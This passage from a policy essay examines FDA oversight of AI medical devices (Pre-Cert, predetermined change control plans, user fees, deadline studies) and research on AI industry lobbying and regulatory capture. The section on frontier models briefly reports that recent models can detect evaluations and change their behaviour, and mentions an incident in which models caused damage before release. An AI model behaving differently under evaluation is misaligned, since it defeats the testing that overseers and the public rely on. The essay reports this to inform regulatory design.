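Most of these problems were legal or practical, and a new law could solve them. The report's more important finding was that appraising a company could not replace checks on clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. These checks were especially valuable for riskier and novel devices. The FDA could not yet identify even a set of low-risk devices for which the appraisal alone would be enough. This makes sense because a company with excellent habits can still build a tool that misses tumours in dense breast tissue if it trained the tool on too few scans of such tissue.

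The agency decided that Pre-Cert was not practical under existing law. At least one expert had warned it of this early on and felt vindicated, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*. The FDA took a long time, five years, to reach this conclusion, but it tested the idea on a small scale, kept the existing protection in place during the test, and published the disappointing result. The participants did not get the lighter reviews that would have benefited them. However, the FDA also used its report to ask for more power, which gave it some reason to blame existing law.

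### Approving the changes in advance

While Pre-Cert was still running, the FDA suggested a narrower approach in an April 2019 discussion paper. A company could describe its planned changes when it first applied, so the agency could review them along with the device. The FDA asked the public 18 questions about the proposal, held workshops, and took advice from a committee of patients.

Congress wrote predetermined change control plans into law in December 2022, three months after the Pre-Cert report. The law covers plans for individual devices, not certificates for companies. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the company can make the changes it describes without a new application, as long as the company follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. This is layering, because the law added the plans and kept the old routes to market.

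In the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the agency asks for three things:

- **A description of modifications** lists the specific changes the company intends to make. The FDA wants a limited number, each of which the company can test.
- **A modification protocol** sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, including the results it must achieve before release.
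- **An impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will reduce the risks.

The guidance is only advice, but a company with an authorised plan must follow that plan. Selling a device that departs from it is generally illegal, and the FDA can ask a court to stop the sales or seize the product. AI companies also set out in advance, in their own safety frameworks, what will happen when a model changes, but no outsider has to approve those frameworks.

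The law also guards against a gradual decline in standards. Under the 510(k) route, a company can seek clearance for a new device by comparing it with an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, the company must use the version the FDA reviewed before those changes. It can use the updated version only after the agency has cleared that version in a later application. Otherwise, a series of small changes that nobody at the FDA had examined could become the standard for the next company's product.

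### A plan for an invented scan reader

A hypothetical tool examines CT scans of adults' heads and moves those with suspected bleeding to the top of the radiologist's queue. The version the FDA authorised catches 88% of bleeds and wrongly flags 10% of scans without one. Under the tool's plan, the company may retrain it once a year and make it work with two more brands of scanner.

The plan requires each retrained version to detect more than 88% of bleeds, by a statistically significant margin, and to wrongly flag no more than 10% of scans without bleeds. The company must test each version on scans from hospitals that supplied none of the training data, and three radiologists must agree on which of those scans show a bleed.

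In the first year, the new version catches 368 of the 400 bleeds in the test, or 92%. The margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points, so the true figure is probably above 89% and the tool passes this part of the test. If the company had collected only 100 bleeds and the tool had caught 92% of them, the margin would have been about 5.3 points. The true figure could then have been as low as 87%, which is worse than the original version, and the company could not have released the update under its plan.

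| What the company wants to do | New FDA review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Release a retrained version that passes every test** | No | The plan covers it |
| **Add one of the two scanner brands, with equally good results** | No | The plan covers it |
| **Release a version that catches more bleeds but wrongly flags 14% of other scans** | Yes | It fails one of the agreed tests |
| **Use one radiologist instead of three to set the right answers** | Almost certainly | The change is in the plan but the method is not |
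| **Flag strokes caused by clots as well** | Yes | It gives the tool a new use |
| **Offer the tool for children** | Yes | It adds patients outside the authorised group |

The FDA gives similar examples. In one, an imaginary company sells software that checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, then retrains it to spot collapsed lungs too. The company needs a new review because its plan didn't include the new function, even though that function is just as accurate as the old one.

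After a permitted update, the company keeps the test results in its own records, changes the label if necessary and tells its customers. The FDA does not intend to review whether such updates were adequate, although it expects a summary of them in the company's next application. In effect, the agency approves the test and the company decides whether each update passes. A careless company could mislabel some of the new scans and pass a version that should have failed. Monitoring after release might catch the mistake, and the agency asks whether a plan includes monitoring and a way to return to the previous version.

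Some software could retrain itself while hospitals use it, with no person approving each change. The FDA is willing to consider plans for such software but expects them to be more complicated, and it suggests limiting how far the automatic changes can go.

### Fees, deadlines and a bargain every five years

The FDA reviews these applications partly with the applicants' money. In 1991 it took an average of 33 months to review a drug. The next year Congress let it charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency agreed to decide faster. By 2001 the average had fallen to 19 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. Congress extended the system to medical devices in 2002.

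Fees have since grown much faster than taxpayers' contribution. The table uses figures from the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026).

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole agency: taxes** | $3.29 billion | $3.43 billion |
| **Whole agency: fees** | $2.77 billion (46%) | $3.64 billion (52%) |
| **Devices programme: taxes** | $408 million | $455 million |
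| **Devices programme: fees** | $220 million (35%) | $459 million (50%) |

These averages hide large differences. Fees cover 73% of the human drugs programme but only about 1% of the food programme.

Congress built in some protection against dependence on company fees. The FDA can't collect device fees in a year when taxpayer funding for devices falls below a set minimum. Companies pay when they apply, whatever the FDA decides, and the money goes into a common pool. They have no other American regulator to choose, so the FDA has less reason than most fee-funded bodies to fear losing customers.

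Industry has more influence over the terms of the system. The fees for medical products expire every five years unless Congress renews them. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the companies and consults patients, doctors and academics at the same time. Some of the companies' requests are for things other than leniency. In FDA minutes from the latest round, they asked for written assurance that money for staff promised under the current deal would carry over into the next.

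The current user-fee agreement for devices also rewards speed. The FDA may collect higher fees if it meets certain goals for reviewing applications, and in 2025 this raised its revenue target by $17.3 million, or about 4%, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments of 2022*. The agreement can also cut fees if the agency misses its hiring goals. It offers no similar bonus for finding a dangerous device after hospitals have started using it.

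### Drugs approved just before the deadline

If deadlines make reviewers rush, the drugs they approve at the last moment should have more safety problems later. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) tested this by comparing drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. It checked which ones had later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

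Carpenter and his colleagues first reported serious problems with 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others. The FDA challenged their data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings, replied that many were also missing from the agency's own records, and put the raw data online. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for approvals from 1993 to 2005. Of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% had serious problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

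The correction reduced the ratio between the groups from nearly five to about three, which is still large. But the percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If four of those 13 were misclassified, the rate near deadlines would fall from 15% to about 10%.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody assigned drugs to early or late approval at random. Reviewers presumably take longer over drugs with worrying side effects, so these drugs would tend to cluster near the deadline and cause more problems later even if nobody had rushed. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, raised this kind of objection to a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and other colleagues. After correcting what they saw as errors and adding variables the follow-up had left out, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Clark Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had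 replied to the 2008 study, so both sides had a position to defend.

The evidence is strong enough to take the danger seriously, but not to establish how large it is. It also concerns deadlines more than fees. The fees pay for reviewers, and the same deadlines without that money would probably have led to more rushing. A count of safety problems leaves out the patients who benefited from getting a good drug a year earlier.

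### AI devices in 2025 and 2026

The FDA kept building on its change plans both before and after Donald Trump returned to office. In January 2025, shortly before the inauguration, it published guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, which is listed in Ketryx's *A Complete Guide to the FDA's AI/ML Guidance for Medical Devices*. In August it reissued its advice on change plans, with the same three parts, as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The policy had begun under Trump's first administration and became law under Joe Biden. Elections therefore explain much less here than at the American AI safety institute, perhaps because both parties favor getting better medical software to patients sooner.

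In 2026 the FDA and the device industry agreed on a draft fee deal for the financial years 2028 to 2032. It would give the agency's digital health centre more money to keep up with AI and keep the current goals for reviewing applications. Fees would fall for many American companies and rise for foreign ones. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, said the deal was meant to help AI products, among others, and linked it to the FDA's work on "removing barriers" to medical products, according to RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency*.

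The draft is weaker on staffing. Under the current deal, companies agreed to pay more so that the device centre could hire over 500 people, MedTech Dive reports. The draft replaces yearly hiring targets, and the penalties for missing them, with public reports on recruitment. If applications keep increasing and hiring doesn't, reviewers will have more work under the same deadlines, the conditions in which they are most likely to rush. Some of the deal's supporters share this concern, according to MichBio's *Stakeholders Generally Back Draft MDUFA VI Letter Despite Concerns*.

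Patient groups want more attention to safety after devices go on sale, according to the headline of the Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund's *Device firms back latest MDUFA deal, while patients want postmarket safety*. They have a good case, because the change plans make that stage more important. When the FDA reviewed every significant update, it could find a fault before it reached patients. Now, for updates within a plan, the first check is the company's own testing and the next is use in hospitals.

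User fee rules oblige the FDA to spend a minimum amount of taxpayers' money on reviews, even if it has to cut other work. In 2025, agency staff feared that a House spending bill would force them to make such cuts to meet the minimums, according to the Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers*.

Faster approval can also benefit patients. If hospitals using the scan reader saw 10,000 patients with bleeding each year, raising the detection rate from 88% to 92% would flag 400 more of them. A six-month wait for approval would therefore leave about 200 patients' scans in the ordinary queue, where a radiologist would still read them, but later. But an update that did badly on one hospital's scanners could miss patients there for months, because a good average across hospitals would hide the problem.

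The faster route seems worth the risk for a narrow change that a company can measure and quickly reverse, provided someone checks the results in each hospital. The case is much weaker when a tool takes on a new task, and the FDA is right to require a fresh review for that kind of change.

Congress must receive the final recommendations by 15 January 2027, and the current device fees expire on 30 September. Lawmakers can change the deal, but the devices programme would lose half of its money if they didn't renew the fees. That gives them a strong reason to accept most of what the agency and the companies have agreed.

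### What general-purpose AI could borrow

Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI and rated the FDA's accountability as strong, partly because it can order recalls and withdraw a product's authorisation. The voluntary commitments of frontier developers were at the bottom of the comparison. These are one person's ratings, and Rost acknowledges that the FDA may do better because it is a mature institution or because it oversees simpler technology.

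The change plan could be useful for frontier models. A regulator might let a developer release monthly updates that improve a model's coding, as long as the updated model still refused dangerous biology requests at an agreed rate. The developer would know the conditions in advance, and breaking them would be illegal. The regulator could also copy the rule on comparisons, so that each update had to be as safe as the last version the regulator had examined, not just as safe as last month's.

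Pre-Cert is evidence against licensing AI companies instead of checking their models. The FDA had the cooperation of nine companies that volunteered and a clear idea of what a good medical product does, but it still found that knowing the company could not replace testing the product.

The FDA's records would also be worth copying. Carpenter and the FDA could argue over whether deadlines did harm because both had approval dates and lists of later safety problems. Nobody can have that argument about OpenAI's safety committee, because it has not published which models it delayed or for how long.

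The biggest obstacle is that general-purpose models, unlike medical devices, have no intended use. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that detects when a patient in intensive care is becoming unstable. The new version turns out to predict instability before it starts, but the company can't advertise this ability without another review. A frontier model may gain dozens of unplanned abilities with each release, so under this rule almost every new version would fall outside its plan and need a full review.

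The FDA has little experience with this problem. By early 2025 it had not authorised any device based on generative AI. In a presentation on the subject, the FDA said it might require special safeguards for such devices, including a plan to monitor their performance after sale.

Frontier models are also harder to test. Rost notes that recent ones can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, which a scan reader can't do. The FDA's change plans govern what a company may put on the market, so they would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, in which the models caused damage before release.

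Fees could help a new AI regulator pay for skilled staff, but copying the FDA's five-year fee agreements with device companies would be risky. About 30,000 device establishments are registered with the FDA, so no single company matters much to its budget. A frontier AI regulator might depend on a dozen companies, and two or three of them could pay most of the fees. The FDA's tobacco fees are a better model. The agency expects to collect about $712 million from tobacco companies in the 2027 financial year under a law that doesn't expire, so it doesn't have to renegotiate its goals with them to keep receiving the money.

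## What studies of industry influence have measured

Research on AI companies' influence rarely has two groups to compare, unlike the study of drug-review deadlines. It relies mainly on interviews, news reports, lobbying registers and letters to regulators. These sources are good evidence that companies try hard to influence policy, but much weaker evidence of what those efforts achieve.

### What it takes to show capture

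Carpenter and Moss set three conditions for claiming that an industry has captured a regulator. The researcher must define the public interest specifically enough that someone could show the definition is wrong. Policy must have shifted from that interest towards the industry's. The industry must also have intended the shift and done enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Heavy lobbying is evidence that companies tried to influence policy, but not that they changed the outcome or harmed the public. A company can spend millions and lose, as those that wanted the EU to pause its rules for general-purpose models did. It can also lobby for a change that would have happened anyway, or for one that leaves the public better off. Companies have more reason to lobby when a proposed law would be expensive for them, so the most heavily lobbied law may be one of the strictest.

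Showing that an industry gained from a rule isn't enough to establish regulatory capture. George Stigler, the economist whose 1971 theory made capture famous, wanted to infer a rule's real purpose from who benefited. Another economist, Roger Noll, objected that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for beneficiaries will find some.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to try to abolish the new federal railway commission, because the companies could make it useful to them. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one person with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

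Even the unusually well-documented history of the American executive order of June 2026 does not meet this standard. Some industry officials pushed for a shorter access period and the final order had one, but nobody can say whether the cut harmed the public without knowing how long the tests take.

New Rambler Review calls this standard "exceptionally demanding", and Carpenter and Moss admit that probably no case meets it without controversy. They accept that they may miss some real capture, because they think false alarms are far more common. They also warn against treating capture as a reason to abolish a rule. Under what they call weak capture, industry influence reduces the good a rule does, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it.

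### Seventeen interviews

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities and think tanks, mostly in the United States. They sought out people with different political views but approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed the experts a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

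Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, and advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners with officials, came up in 13. Influence over academic research came up in 10, and companies' control of information about their own systems in 9. Overwhelming officials with more material than they can read came up in only one.

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. An official who spends an hour with a company discussing how to measure a chatbot's errors may never ask whether the police should use it.

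The counts are useful for deciding where to look, since people in quite different jobs named the same channels. They don't measure how often companies use a channel or how well it works. Donations came up in only four interviews, but one large donation could matter more than a year of panel discussions. The table may also have prompted some answers, and agenda-setting is so broad that almost any conversation with an official could count as an example.

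Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about the classic danger of large companies using heavy regulation to keep out small ones. Wei and colleagues also asked what AI regulation should achieve, and the experts named 14 different goals, from preventing harm to competitiveness. If specialists give such different answers, it will be difficult to define the public interest as precisely as Carpenter and Moss require.

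The interviews took place before any of the governments discussed was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI, so they can't show how companies behave when they want to change an existing rule.

### A hundred news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, tried to cover the subject more systematically. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories:

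- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying
- conflicts of interest, such as officials who own shares in companies they oversee
- pressure through the market
- breaking or evading the law
- influence over research and public debate

They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection they had built up while discussing regulatory capture. The other 75 came from a search for news around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. From more than 24,000 results, they kept only Reuters articles, because of the agency's reputation for reliability, and narrowed the list by title before taking a sample. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes all 100 articles as coming from around these events, but they chose only the 75 that way.

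Two researchers separately listed the mechanisms in each article. Their lists matched exactly for 21 articles, overlapped partly for 44, and had nothing in common for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and agreed on a joint list, dropping any mechanism for which one of them still found the evidence too thin. Discussion can correct an overlooked passage or a misread definition, but with so little initial agreement, another team using the same instructions might well reach different totals.

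Birhane and colleagues counted 249 instances of capture in the articles. The largest categories were influence over research and public debate, and breaking or evading the law, mainly in disputes over antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour. About half of the articles also contained an argument that they saw as justifying capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

How often a mechanism or argument appeared depended heavily on how the team had found the articles.

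| | In the 25 articles from the researchers' collection | In the 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| **Lobbying** | 40% | 3% |
| **People moving between government and industry** | 24% | 5% |
| **"Regulation stifles innovation"** | 24% | 13% |
| **Complaints about red tape** | 28% | 11% |
| **Competitiveness as a reason for fewer rules** | 24% | 8% |

Researchers interested in capture naturally save stories about lobbying, while a news agency at a summit mostly reports announcements. Neither percentage is an estimate of how much lobbying took place, because a private dinner with a minister usually produces no article and a single lawsuit can produce dozens. The team also selected Reuters articles whose titles contained certain words, including "antitrust" and the names of large companies, which probably helps explain why lawbreaking ranks so high.

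The Reuters articles from around the 2025 Paris summit contained about three mechanisms of industry influence each, compared with two in the earlier periods. Companies may have increased their efforts by then, or Reuters may have covered those efforts more closely.

The list also covers much more than capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. It includes a company complaining that a rule is unfair, and a government adopting an argument that industry favours. A finance minister who says that strict rules will lead to job losses may have heard this from a lobbyist, or may have reached the same view from unemployment figures.

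Birhane and colleagues say that they did not measure the extent of capture or its effect on regulation. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, but their counts can't show that it is one. The list of mechanisms seems more valuable than the totals because it gives journalists and auditors specific things to check.

### Money, meetings and jobs

The EU's transparency register gives a more direct measure of effort. The digital industry's declared spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, which reports a study by two campaign groups. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*.

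That is a 56% increase in four years, though prices also rose sharply. The totals cover privacy, competition and other digital laws as well as AI, so they don't measure what companies spent on the AI Act alone.

Wei and colleagues collected older figures on access. In 2023, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry. In the United States, the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. These figures suggest that officials in both places were hearing from companies far more than from anybody else while many of the first rules were still being drafted. They can't show whether European or American officials faced more pressure, because the European figure counts meetings and the American figures count lobbyists.

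There is less evidence on people moving between government and industry. Birhane and colleagues found ten high-profile cases: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of them, a public official also held a stake in a company while in office. Ten cases from a sample of news articles can't show which country has the bigger problem, since American officials and companies get more coverage.

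The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much moves from agencies to companies mattered in early 2024. One expected such moves to become as common as in the defence industry once a company's survival could depend on how an agency interprets one line of a law. Counting moves leaves out what people did before they left. A stronger study would follow everyone who worked on AI at an agency, including those who stayed or went to universities, and check whether those who later joined companies had made decisions more favourable to companies.

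### Comparing rules with what companies asked for

Some researchers have compared official texts with companies' requests, which comes closer to measuring results. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals, article by article, with technology companies' positions. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) found that seven of eight major changes closely matched what large companies or their lobby groups wanted.

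Many of the demands came before the proposals, which fits the claim of influence. But both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, and they started from changes the Commission had proposed, which left out requests it had turned down. Suppose companies made 50 requests and got seven, while consumer groups made ten and got five. A study that looked only at the companies' seven successes would make them seem much more powerful than the consumer groups, though they succeeded 14% of the time and the consumer groups 50%. The eight changes also include some to privacy law, and Parliament and the Council later rejected parts of the AI proposal.

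*AI in every home*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes a similar comparison for Donald Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan. It compares the final recommendations with the comments of some 755 organisations. The White House received 10,068 submissions on the plan, according to IFP, a think tank, so a match is weak evidence of influence, because almost any recommendation will resemble something that somebody asked for. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) found that the private sector broadly favoured light regulation but was "far from monolithic".

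Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI to test whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. They found that universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length. This doesn't show that companies lack influence. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, so companies may leave the detailed argument to the associations that represent them. Companies can also make their case in private.

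Tran and colleagues could not test whether any of these comments changed a rule, because many of the proposals have not led to one. Research on American regulation in general has tested for such effects, with mixed results. Some of the studies Tran and colleagues review find that businesses influence final rules more than other commenters do. Another, covering 854 rules, finds that about two-thirds of the comments agencies cite led to no change in the binding text.

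*DOCKET* (2026), which tests how well AI can help people comment on draft rules, includes a measure of borrowed wording. An AI model compared 1,000 pairs of comments and final provisions and classified the agency as having adopted the commenter's phrasing in 13.8% of them, responded to the concern in its own words in 15.8%, and rejected the suggestion in 35.4%. Every provision in the sample was new or had changed since the draft, so agencies presumably adopt phrasing from a smaller share of all comments. Borrowed wording does not prove harm, since an agency may copy a sentence because it corrects a mistake.

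None of these studies compares AI rules that companies lobbied over with similar rules that they did not. Without such a comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of lobbying from what officials would have done anyway.

### The case for listening to companies

Regulators need information that companies have about their own systems. For this reason, Wei and colleagues call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency, in which respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

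*Regulatory capture and quality* uses a mathematical model to argue that making officials completely immune to industry influence is not generally the best policy. Suppose a regulator plans to require three months of testing, and a company could run a costly study to find out whether the last two months ever catch anything. The company will pay for the study only if the results might change the regulator's mind. But a misleading study could also change the regulator's mind, so somebody independent has to be able to check it.

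That check matters for AI because much of the research is new. In the comments that Tran and colleagues studied, 64% of businesses' citations of their own research were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. Unreviewed papers are normal in AI and can be sound, but a small agency may not have anyone who can judge whether they are.

Some companies have also asked for binding rules, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026, which suggests that companies do not always want less regulation. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study said a company may support rules because it sincerely wants the public to be safe, or because it sees a political advantage when its rivals' behavior is unpopular. They said it may also want the law to require what it already does, so that competitors have to pay for the same precautions.

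A company's support for a rule is more convincing when the rule would cost it at least as much as it would cost its rivals, and when the company says the same thing in private. Wei and colleagues note that many companies are much less supportive of regulation in private than in public. If legislators published the amendments that companies send them, outsiders could compare companies' private and public positions.
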